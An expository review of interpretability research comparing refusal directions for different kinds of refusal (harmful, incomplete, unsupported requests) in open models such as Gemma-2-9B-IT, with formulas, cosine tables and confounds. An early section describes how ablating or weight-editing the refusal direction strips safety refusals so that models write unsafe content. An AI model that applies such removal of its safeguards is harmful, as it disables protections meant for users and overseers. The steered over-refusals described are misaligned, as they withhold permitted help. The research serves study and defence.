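# Category-specific refusal directions in language models

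## What is a refusal direction, and which kinds of refusal are compared?

Conversational language models decline some requests, for several reasons. A model declines to explain how to build a bomb because the answer is dangerous. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram. A careful model holds back because the user has left out the dog's weight. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) mentions a request to summarise the page behind a link, which a model without web access has to decline. The three replies can look much alike, down to the opening apology, so their wording does not show whether the model does the same thing internally each time.

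A language model processes a request as long lists of numbers called activations. A refusal direction is a direction in the space of those numbers that separates the requests a model refuses from the requests it answers. A category direction is a refusal direction computed from only one kind of refused request, such as hate speech or incomplete requests. If all refusals depended on a single internal signal, the category directions would largely coincide, and switching off one kind of refusal would switch off the rest. That would be a problem for a developer who wants fewer safety refusals but doesn't want the model to invent a dose for a dog whose weight is unknown.

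Reading and changing activations requires the model's weights, so researchers use open models. Most of the evidence on categories comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

### The residual stream and the formulas

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the vector has several thousand entries. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

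Researchers usually read the vector on one of the formatting tokens between the user's last word and the model's first, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to reply. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) read it at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, on a formatting token just before the reply.

Four formulas cover most of what follows. The dot in them is the dot product, the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries.

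- **Difference in means:** r = mean(refused) − mean(answered). Dividing r by its own length then gives a direction of length 1.
- **Cosine similarity:** for two directions of length 1, cos(r₁, r₂) = r₁ · r₂. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
- **Steering:** x′ = x + αr. The number α sets how hard the push is.
- **Ablation:** x′ = x − (x · r)r. This removes from x whatever lies along r and leaves the rest alone.

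An invented model whose residual stream has only three entries shows how they work. Suppose the average activations are these:

| | Dangerous requests | Requests with a missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mean when refused | (4, 5, 2) | (1, 5, 5) |
| Mean of answered requests | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Difference | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 3) |
| Length of the difference | 5 | 5 |
| Category direction | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |

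The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64. They share the second entry and differ in the other two.

Steering an average harmless request, x = (1, 1, 2), by adding the danger direction with α = 5 gives (4, 5, 2), the average of the refused dangerous requests. Because the directions overlap, this also moves the activation 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 units along the missing-detail direction. The useful size of α depends on the model. Joad and colleagues used 100 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 in Meta's Llama-3-8B.

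The average refused request with a missing detail is x = (1, 5, 5). To ablate the danger direction from it, we compute x · r = 4.6 and subtract 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves (−1.76, 1.32, 5). The same operation turns the average answered request into (0.16, −0.12, 2). Ablation reduces the distance between these two averages along the missing-detail direction from 5 to 2.95. About 59% of the gap remains, which is 1 minus the square of the cosine between the danger and missing-detail directions. The gap between the average dangerous request and the average answered request disappears completely.

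In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.4 is a substantial overlap. Cosine similarity alone can't show whether two directions affect behaviour in the same way. Layers after the intervention respond non-linearly to activations, so a model might refuse whenever an activation moves far enough along either of two quite different directions, which only steering and ablation experiments can test.

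### One direction for all harmful requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They drew harmful instructions for the refused side from four existing collections, and harmless instructions for the answered side from Alpaca, a general set of tasks for training assistants. Averaging over 128 instructions on each side gave one candidate vector for every layer and every formatting token after the instruction. They used another 32 instructions per side to find the candidate that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, with little other change to the model.

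Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals, and the models wrote unsafe content. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, a steered Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

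Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by editing the weights so that no layer could write along the direction. On 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, this raised the share that Alibaba's Qwen 72B fulfilled from 8.5% to 78.0%. The edited version of Meta's Llama-2 7B fulfilled 22.6% of the requests with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it.

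These experiments did not show whether different categories of refusal have different directions. The refused prompts used to find the direction were all harmful instructions, as were the prompts used to test ablation, so the result does not cover refusals due to missing details or tasks beyond a model's abilities. The scoring also did not distinguish between reasons for refusal, because it counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal.

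Pooling also hides differences among harmful requests, because the pooled difference is a weighted average of the category differences. Suppose the two columns of the invented example stood for weapons and fraud, in equal numbers. The pooled difference would be (1.5, 4, 1.5), which has a cosine of 0.91 with each category direction, although the two category directions have a cosine of only 0.64 with each other. Ablating the pooled direction would leave 18% of the gap for either category. A single pooled direction can therefore control refusals well even when the categories have distinct directions.

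Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) reported several independent directions, and Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

### Harm types and refusal reasons

"Kinds of refusal" can mean harm types or refusal reasons. A harm type is the kind of danger or offence in a request, such as weapons, hate, fraud or privacy violation. A refusal reason is why the model declines: safety, inability, missing information or ignorance. Harm types all fall under safety. A model could have one direction for all harm types and another for missing information, such as a dog's weight. Or its directions for weapons and hate could differ as much from each other as either does from its direction for missing information. Evidence that directions differ by harm type is therefore not evidence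 that they differ by refusal reason, or vice versa.

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, drew the broad line between requests a model cannot fulfil and requests it should not fulfil. They found that earlier classification schemes concentrated on the second group, and they built a scheme of 16 categories that covers both. Their definition allows one refusal to belong to several categories at once. A request can be illegal and also beyond the model's abilities, and nothing in the prompt settles which of the two produced the refusal.

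Refusals also differ in the reason the model gives. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts from 14 harm categories to 16 recent models and coded the rationale in each refusal separately from the harm type. The four codes were no rationale, lack of capability, the provider's policy, and ethics or law. Most models mainly gave ethical justifications, but the coding can also record a model refusing a harmful request by saying it lacks the capability. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, similarly labels refusals by whether they cite insufficient evidence, safety or neither.

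Ignorance is the hardest reason for refusal to identify from a prompt alone. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish questions that lack a detail the user could supply from questions with no agreed answer, which no added detail would make answerable. They treat questions about events after a model's training as a separate case. None of these cases quite covers a model not knowing an established fact. Such ignorance depends on the model as much as on the question, so a fixed list of prompts cannot capture it.

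### What the test sets contain

Four public test sets supply the prompts for the broadest comparison so far, in which Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven categories. CoCoNot, which Faeze Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, is the only one of the four that covers the full range of reasons. It has 26 subcategories in five groups:

- **Humanizing requests** treat the model as a person. One prompt asks for its personal opinion on climate change.
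- **Incomplete requests** lack information or rest on a mistake. The dog's dose would fit here, as would the question of when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man", a novel by H. G. Wells.
- **Indeterminate requests** have no settled answer. An example would be how many inhabited planets there are in the galaxy.
- **Unsupported requests** exceed what the model can do, as when a user asks a text-only model to transcribe a recording.
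- **Safety requests** raise concerns about harm. A mild example would be asking for a stranger's home telephone number.

Joad and colleagues used 6,526 CoCoNot prompts, of which 2,596 were safety requests and only 289 were indeterminate. They sorted the non-safety groups by reason for refusal, with humanizing and unsupported requests under capability limits, and incomplete and indeterminate requests under underspecification. The groups overlap. Jain and colleagues found that many humanizing requests ask for stock or other financial recommendations, which a model could decline because it lacks current prices, because it cannot see the user's portfolio, or because financial advice is risky.

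Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built *SORRY-Bench* by merging the categories of ten earlier safety benchmarks into 44 narrow ones and writing or collecting ten prompts for each, 440 in all. The categories form four domains: hate speech (5 categories), assistance with crimes or torts (19), potentially inappropriate topics (15) and potentially unqualified advice (5), which includes financial advice. The first two domains group requests by type of harm. The advice domain is closer to a reason for refusal, since the requests are inoffensive and the concern is whether the model is competent to answer them.

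Models don't always refuse requests that fall into such a scheme's categories. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that only Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every request for unqualified advice, while GPT-4 fulfilled most requests for advice on adult content. A researcher who wants the average activation on refused requests therefore has to run the model first and keep only the prompts it refuses.

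WildGuardMix, a set of 92,000 labelled examples from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), helps with that step. Rao, Han and colleagues used it to train a classifier that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The classifier has to judge refusal separately because a correct answer and a mistaken refusal can both be harmless, as when a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). WildGuardMix also contains many harmless prompts, which Joad and colleagues used as the answered side for the CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench directions as well.

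*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request. It has 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

Weapons and privacy show how much the choice of scheme matters:

| Test set | Weapons requests | Privacy requests |
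|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | Within the safety group | Within the safety group |
| SORRY-Bench | Mainly a category for illegal manufacture, shared with drugs, in the crimes domain; military use is a separate category under inappropriate topics | A category for personal data, with related prompts under harassment and hacking, all in the crimes domain |
| WildGuardMix | No class of their own | One of the four top-level classes |
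| XSTest | No type of their own; building a weapon in the game Minecraft is an example of a safe context | Two of the ten safe types, on public and on fictional figures |

The same label can cover different material in different datasets. WildGuardMix's privacy class includes company secrets and intellectual property, according to the definitions in *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform that uses the dataset. SORRY-Bench separates intellectual property from personal data.

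The crimes domain of SORRY-Bench has 190 prompts, including ten in the personal-data category and ten in the category covering bombs, guns and drugs. A direction averaged over the whole domain cannot show whether a model treats weapons and privacy differently. That comparison needs a separate direction for each category, but ten prompts are few for estimating an average in several thousand dimensions. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts on each side.

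## How much do the directions for different kinds of refusal overlap?

Joad and colleagues give the most complete answer so far, but only for one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. They computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and the cosine similarity between every pair. Some pairs almost coincide, and others are close to perpendicular. The directions form two loose clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for inability and missing information.

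### Eleven directions, 55 cosines

One set of general safety prompts comes from WildGuardMix, and one set labelled over-refusal comes from XSTest. The other nine are the four domains of SORRY-Bench and the five groups of CoCoNot.

For each set, Joad and colleagues took 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 benign prompts that it answered. They computed each direction as a difference in means at layer 20. Eleven directions make 11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 55 pairs. These six include the highest and the lowest cosine:

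| Direction | Compared with | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Crime assistance | 0.917 |
| Hate speech | Inappropriate topics | 0.862 |
| Indeterminate | Unsupported | 0.795 |
| General safety | Crime assistance | 0.734 |
| General safety | Incomplete | 0.127 |
| Over-refusal | Incomplete | −0.062 |

A cosine of 0.917 corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees, and a cosine of 0.127 to about 83 degrees. By the formula in the previous section, removing the hate speech direction from layer 20 would leave about 16% of the gap between refused and answered requests along the crime assistance direction. Removing the general safety direction would leave about 98% of the gap along the incomplete direction.

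Of the eleven directions, the general safety direction is the closest to the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found for harmful requests. Their direction therefore probably has little in common with whatever makes the model decline to answer when a user leaves out the dog's weight.

The label "over-refusal" may be wrong. Joad and colleagues describe the refused prompts in this set as harmless prompts that sound dangerous in their main text, but as XSTest's unsafe prompts in an appendix, with the safe lookalikes on the answered side. The appendix is probably right, because the set had 128 refused prompts to draw from, and in a separate check they found only 23 refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. If so, the value of −0.062 is from a comparison of dangerous requests with incomplete ones, and we can learn little from it about mistaken refusals, whose directions are less stable.

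### What counts as a high or low cosine?

As a lower reference point, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and nearly every cosine in the matrix is many times larger. To see where the 0.02 comes from, suppose we rotate the coordinates so that one direction lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the other direction. Gemma-2-9B-IT's residual stream has 3,584 entries, and the squares of a direction's entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/3,584 and a typical entry is about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, in size.

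However, random directions are a weak baseline. The directions for two unrelated kinds of refusal could have a cosine above 0.02 just because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others, or because ten of the eleven sets took their benign prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool.

As an upper reference point, Joad and colleagues measured how similar a category's directions are when computed from different samples of prompts. They repeatedly drew 32 refused and 32 answered prompts from the same category and recomputed the direction each time. The average cosine between two such directions ranged from 0.975 for incomplete requests to 0.990 for crime assistance. It fell to 0.956 when they drew from all of CoCoNot, as expected from a pool that mixes several kinds of refusal.

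Some of these samples shared many prompts. Only 47 hate speech prompts remained after filtering, so any two samples of 32 had at least 17 in common. Unqualified advice had 48 prompts and incomplete requests had 55. Repeated prompts make a direction look steadier than it would with new ones. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because crime assistance had 128 usable prompts and its direction was the steadiest.

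In another check, Joad and colleagues used a much larger pool of 11,872 refused harmful requests and 8,048 answered benign ones. They drew 100 samples, each with 32 requests of each kind, and compared each sample's direction with the direction from the full pool. The average cosine was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90. If the errors in two samples are independent, the cosine between their directions should be about 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92.

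By this standard, the directions for hate speech and crime assistance, which have a cosine similarity of 0.917, are about as close as those from two samples of general harmful requests. The evidence that they differ is therefore weak. Sampling error of this size could not lower the cosine between two estimates of the same direction to 0.6, let alone 0.127, so most of the categories have distinct but clearly related directions.

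Thirty-two prompts per side is still fewer than the minimum of 60 to 90 pairs of safety prompts that Frank (2026) recommends in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Frank compared safety directions with directions for politically sensitive topics. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine between the safety and political directions fell from 0.83 with 8 pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120. However, Joad and colleagues' resampling suggests that 32 prompts per side are enough in Gemma-2-9B-IT. When they repeated their steering experiments in that model with up to 128 refused prompts per category, refusal rates changed by at most four percentage points. They did not publish a matrix from those larger samples.

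The measured overlap also depends on how the directions are computed. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) computed two directions from the same harmful and neutral prompts in Gemma-2-9B-IT, one as a difference in means and one by fitting a linear classifier. The two had a cosine of only 0.68. The small sample may explain part of the gap, since many directions can perfectly separate ten prompts per category. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports pairwise cosines from 0.09 to 0.64 among six candidate refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B. All 55 cosines in Joad and colleagues' matrix come from one method, so they are comparable with each other, but a cosine of 0.5 in another paper may mean something different.

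### Two clusters and the sets between them

Joad and colleagues grouped the directions by hierarchical clustering, which starts with eleven separate directions and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. They used 1 minus the cosine as the distance. If we measure the distance between groups by averaging over their members, the directions for hate speech and crime assistance join first, at a distance of 0.083. CoCoNot's safety requests join them next, followed by inappropriate topics. Indeterminate and unsupported requests form a separate group at 0.205. Incomplete requests join that group later, followed by humanizing requests. The last step merges the two remaining groups at a distance of 0.58.

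The procedure always ends with a single group, so a researcher has to decide where to cut it off. Joad and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares a direction's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the direction sits well inside its cluster, and a score near 0 puts it on the border. Two clusters gave the best score:

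- **The safety cluster** contains general safety, over-refusal, hate speech, crime assistance, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice and CoCoNot's safety requests.
- **The non-safety cluster** contains humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests.

Measuring the distance between groups by their two farthest members gives the same two clusters. However, the silhouette score is only defined for two or more clusters, so it could never have favoured a single one. The cosines themselves show how far apart the clusters are:

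| | Pairs | Average cosine | Range | Pairs between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the safety cluster | 21 | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 | 3 |
| Within the non-safety cluster | 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 | 1 |
| Between the clusters | 28 | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 | 14 |

Only 18 of the 55 pairs of directions have cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, the range Joad and colleagues call typical. Another 26 pairs have higher cosines, 22 of them within a cluster, and the remaining 11 have lower cosines, 10 of them between clusters. The pairs outside the typical range include hate speech and crime assistance, whose directions are nearly the same, and general safety and incomplete requests, whose directions are nearly orthogonal.

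In this matrix, the refusal directions for different harm types are similar. Those for hate speech, crime assistance and inappropriate topics have cosines of 0.81 to 0.92 with each other, although these are broad domains rather than narrow types such as weapons or privacy. The safety directions differ more from the non-safety directions than from each other.

Within the non-safety cluster, directions for refusals with the same reason are about as similar as directions for refusals with different reasons. The two reasons are capability limits (humanizing and unsupported requests) and underspecification (incomplete and indeterminate requests). The average cosine is 0.65 for the two pairs with the same reason and 0.64 for the four pairs with different reasons. The highest cosine in the cluster, 0.795, is between indeterminate and unsupported requests, which have different reasons. If the model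 used a separate mechanism for each reason, the cosines should be higher within each reason than across them, so these results give no evidence that it separates "I can't do that" from "the question has no clear answer".

Two members of the safety cluster sit close to the border:

| Set | Average cosine with the other safety sets | Average cosine with the non-safety sets |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot's safety requests | 0.77 | 0.64 |
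| Unqualified advice | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| General safety, for comparison | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The position of the direction for unqualified advice makes sense, since a model could decline to give such advice because it might cause harm or because the model lacks the competence. The position of the direction for CoCoNot's safety requests is harder to explain, because it is closer to the directions for indeterminate requests (0.719) and unsupported requests (0.692) than to the one for general safety (0.663). All four non-safety sets also come from CoCoNot, so part of this closeness may reflect the style of the prompts.

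The choice of test set makes a large difference to any comparison between safety and missing information. These are the cosines between the direction for incomplete requests and each direction in the safety cluster:

| Safety set | Cosine with incomplete requests |
|---|---|
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | −0.062 |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 0.127 |
| Inappropriate topics (SORRY-Bench) | 0.379 |
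| Crime assistance (SORRY-Bench) | 0.402 |
| Hate speech (SORRY-Bench) | 0.415 |
| Unqualified advice (SORRY-Bench) | 0.468 |
| Safety requests (CoCoNot) | 0.550 |

The cosine between the directions for safety refusals and refusals over missing details depends on which safety data is used. Switching from hate speech to crime assistance within SORRY-Bench changes it by 0.013, while switching from WildGuardMix's general safety set to CoCoNot's safety set changes it by 0.423, so no single value represents the overlap between the two kinds of refusal.

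The matrix also gives the cosine between each direction and the average of all eleven. This cosine equals the sum of the direction's row divided by the square root of the sum of all 121 entries. It is 0.96 for CoCoNot's safety requests, 0.91 for crime assistance, 0.69 for general safety, 0.60 for incomplete requests and 0.57 for over-refusal. The average leans towards safety because seven of the eleven sets belong to that cluster, but every category overlaps substantially with it, even categories that barely overlap with each other. The previous section's invented example showed the same pooling effect.

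### Other and larger models

The full matrix covers only Gemma-2-9B-IT. Joad and colleagues also ran steering and ablation experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, but published no cosines between categories for either model.

Comparisons by other researchers cover fewer kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova found a cosine similarity of 0.25 between the directions for refusing harmful requests and refusing questions about the model itself in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and 0.28 in the 2-billion-parameter version. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a similarity of 0.41 between the directions for mistaken and justified refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to lack of knowledge with safety refusals in six models.

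Other work compares directions meant to capture how a model represents different types of harm, rather than how it refuses. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven harm types in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They removed the part that each direction shared with a general harm direction and found that the remainder could still cause refusals for some types. In an exploratory post about Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace compared the directions for seven harm types pairwise. Violence, drugs and weapons, and two kinds of crime had similar directions, and privacy was the clearest outlier.

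These results are consistent with partial overlap, but they cannot confirm the two clusters, because none of these comparisons includes incomplete or unsupported requests. No comparable matrix appears to exist for a larger model. Arditi and colleagues studied larger models, but they pooled all harmful requests instead of separating them by category. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where they think richer internal circuitry might change how the directions relate.

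## Do the directions capture the reason for refusing or the prompts' topic and source?

A difference in means includes every average difference between the refused prompts and the answered ones, even differences that have nothing to do with refusing. If the refused prompts are mostly short questions about crime and the answered ones are long questions about cooking, part of the direction will represent crime and part will represent length. The cosines between the eleven directions could therefore reflect the topics of the prompts, the benign prompts that most of the directions have in common, or the datasets that supplied the refused prompts. Different topics would lower the cosine between two directions, and shared benign prompts or a shared dataset would raise it, regardless of how similar the refusals are.

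### Topic

Joad and colleagues checked whether their categories differ mainly in subject matter. They used a language model to write a free-form description of each refused prompt's topic, without giving it the prompt's set or the dataset's classification. They then merged these descriptions into 18 domains. The largest domain, violence and weapons, accounts for only 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appears in all eleven sets, and technology and health each appear in ten.

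They conclude that topic alone cannot explain the differences between the directions. Their evidence rules out the extreme case in which every category has its own topic. But a single prompt is enough for a domain to appear in a set, while a direction depends on the proportion of prompts from each domain. If 60% of the prompts in one set concern violence and 10% in another, whatever violence adds to the activations counts six times as much in the first set's average as in the second's. A stricter test would give every category the same mix of topics and then recompute the cosines.

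In a second experiment, Joad and colleagues kept the topic and changed the reason for refusing. They took the 32 refused prompts behind a direction and had a language model rewrite each one on the same subject, so that it invited a different kind of refusal. The rewriting model saw example prompts from the target category. They then rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts, with benign prompts from the same pool as before, and steered Gemma-2-9B-IT along it while the model answered 50 harmful prompts. Finally, they counted how many of the 50 replies gave the target reason for refusing:

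| Original prompts | Rewritten as | Reason counted | Without steering | With the rebuilt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Capability | Capability | 6 | 26 |
| Safety | Underspecification | Underspecification | 14 | 11 |
| Safety | Modality | Capability | 6 | 5 |
| Underspecification | Safety | Safety | 26 | 33 |
| Capability | Safety | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Modality | Safety | Safety | 26 | 30 |

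Modality requests are for something like audio or images, which a text-only model cannot handle. The clearest success came from rewriting safety prompts as capability requests. When asked about the procedures for human taxidermy, the unsteered model replied that this is illegal, while the steered model replied that, as an AI, it cannot perform actions in the real world.

The other three increases are only four to seven replies out of 50, which could be chance. However, the table compares each rebuilt direction with no steering. A comparison with the original direction would show the effect of the rewriting better, and that effect would probably be larger. In a separate test on 25 harmful prompts per direction, steering Gemma along the original humanizing or unsupported direction produced only capability-style refusals, so 30 or 31 safety-style refusals out of 50 would be a large change.

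Two rewritings failed, both of safety prompts. Joad and colleagues suggest that a model which recognises a request as harmful will give a safety refusal however the request is phrased, so rewriting an obviously harmful request cannot make the model refuse it for a different reason. As evidence, they report that the model gives a safety refusal when a user asks how to erase evidence from a crime scene, but asks for clarification when the user asks how to get rid of "the stuff at the place before they come".

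The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The capability and modality rewritings both aimed at capability-style refusals on the same 50 test prompts, but only the capability rewritings worked. Perhaps the modality rewritings still read as harmful, as a request to transcribe bomb-making instructions would. The model's answers to the rewritten prompts would settle this, but Joad and colleagues do not report them.

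They conclude from the two experiments that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The rewriting experiment shows that changing the reason can change a direction's effect when the topic stays the same. It doesn't show how much of the cosine similarity between two directions comes from topic, because they did not compare the rebuilt directions with the original ones geometrically. The rewritten prompts probably also took on the phrasing of the target category's examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the reason from the wording.

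### The shared baseline

Ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting an average over benign prompts from the same WildGuardMix pool. This shared step gives any two of them some similarity even if their refused prompts have nothing in common, and a short calculation shows how much.

Let a and b be the average activations on two kinds of refused prompts, and let c be the average on the benign prompts. We measure all three from a common centre, such as the model's average activation over prompts of every kind. Suppose the three have nothing in common, so that they are perpendicular to one another. Suppose also that a and b are equally long and that |c|² = k|a|². The two category directions are then a − c and b − c:

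- **Dot product:** (a − c) · (b − c) = a · b − a · c − c · b + |c|² = |c|² = k|a|², because the other three terms are zero.
- **Squared length of each difference:** |a|² + |c|² = (1 + k)|a|².
- **Cosine similarity:** cos(a − c, b − c) = k/(1 + k).

For example, if a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), then k = 1. The differences a − c and b − c are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their cosine is 0.5 because the three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at c, the benign average, is 60 degrees.

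| k | Distance of the benign average from the centre, relative to a category average | Cosine between two unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |

Unrelated categories would produce cosines across the whole typical range of 0.4 to 0.6 if the benign average were about as far from the centre as the refused averages. A k of just 0.72 would be enough to produce the average cosine of 0.42 between the safety and non-safety clusters. Moderate cosines alone are therefore not evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. The real value of k is unknown because the published matrix contains cosines but no lengths.

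Drawing new samples of prompts does not reveal the problem. The benign prompts subtracted each time come from the same pool, so the baseline's contribution is as stable across samples as the rest of the direction.

The baseline cannot explain every cosine in the matrix. To produce the cosine of 0.917 between hate speech and crime assistance, k would have to be about 11, so the benign average would be more than three times as far from the centre as the refused averages.

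It also cannot explain why some pairs have much higher cosines than others, even if the refused averages differ in length. If two categories are unrelated, their cosine is f(a) × f(b), where f(a) = |c| / √(|a|² + |c|²) is a number between 0 and 1. Hate speech has a cosine of 0.695 with general safety and 0.415 with incomplete requests, and those two have a cosine of 0.127 with each other. If all three were unrelated, the product of the first two cosines divided by the third would equal the square of f for hate speech, but the result is 2.27 and the square cannot exceed 1. The refused prompts in these three sets must therefore be related through the reason for refusing, the topic or the wording.

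The XSTest direction lets us partly check whether subtracting a common pool of benign prompts makes the directions more similar, because it uses XSTest's own benign prompts instead. Its average cosine with the four non-safety directions is 0.12, the lowest of any direction in the safety cluster, as we would expect if the common pool raises the other directions' cosines. But its cosine is still 0.715 with crime assistance and 0.632 with general safety, so the similarity among safety refusals does not depend on subtracting the same benign prompts.

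Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured a similar effect of shared data in Moshi, a speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli computed directions for four emotions by subtracting the average activation on neutral recordings from the average on emotional ones, using the same ten speakers throughout. Comparing directions from one half of the speakers with directions from the other half showed that about a third of the similarity between emotions came from the shared voices. The proportion could be quite different for refusal directions, but the same check could be done with separate pools of prompts.

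### The source of the prompts

In the matrix, CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to CoCoNot's indeterminate direction than to the general safety direction from WildGuardMix. So the two directions that share a source are closer together than the two that share a reason for refusal.

Joad and colleagues state that the clusters do not follow the datasets, and point out that CoCoNot's safety requests fall into the safety cluster. They are correct, since the direction for these requests has cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four SORRY-Bench directions, higher than with any other CoCoNot direction. But this is the only set that can separate the reason for refusing from the source of the prompts. All four sets in the non-safety cluster come from CoCoNot, so their clustering could reflect either one. The source could also change many cosines substantially without moving any set into the other cluster.

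The choice of benign prompts makes this more likely. If the refused and benign prompts came from the same dataset, features that all its prompts share would cancel out in the subtraction. But the refused CoCoNot prompts are compared with benign prompts from WildGuardMix, so each direction also contains the average difference between the two datasets. All five CoCoNot directions share this component, and the SORRY-Bench directions share part of it because their benign prompts also come from WildGuardMix.

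| Safety set | Source of refused prompts | Source of benign prompts | Average cosine with the four non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| General safety | WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| Four SORRY-Bench domains | SORRY-Bench | WildGuardMix | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| CoCoNot's safety requests | CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

We would expect this order if the source affects the cosines. The gap of 0.40 between the two sets of general safety requests, from WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, is larger than the gap of 0.29 between the average cosine within the safety cluster and the average between clusters. Content may explain some of the 0.40 gap, because CoCoNot's safety requests include fairly mild ones, which a model may treat more like requests it cannot fulfil.

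*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) confirms that activations carry a lot of information about a prompt's source. A simple classifier used a model's activations to identify which of 17 datasets a prompt came from, with 86% to 89% accuracy. Removing the directions that best identified the dataset improved the detection of malicious prompts by 21 percentage points on one unseen dataset but reduced it by 34 on another. This suggests that information about source overlaps with information about safety.

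Prompt format alone can also change a direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between directions computed from the same datasets with different prompt formats. Some of these formats already included the answer, so the model was at a different stage of its reply. The similarities were still only 0.32 to 0.44 among the formats that left the answer out.

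Classifiers trained on a model's activations can rely more on a prompt's wording than on its meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from a model's activations, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. On new prompts from the same datasets, the classifiers were almost always right. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

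The problem persisted in larger models. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, one classifier was 99% accurate on its own datasets but detected only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A difference in means is simpler than these classifiers, but wording affects it too.

Adding a category direction makes a model refuse, so the directions capture more than the prompts' wording. Each contains something that causes refusal, but this result doesn't show how much of the cosine similarity between two directions comes from that part.

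### A matched control for every refused prompt

A cleaner design would pair every refused prompt with a nearly identical prompt that the model answers. For the question about the dog's prednisone dose, the control could give the dog's weight as 10 kilograms, which makes the answer 50 milligrams. Both prompts have the same drug, animal and style, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what they share. Each category would then have its own baseline, and the common term |c|² would no longer raise every cosine.

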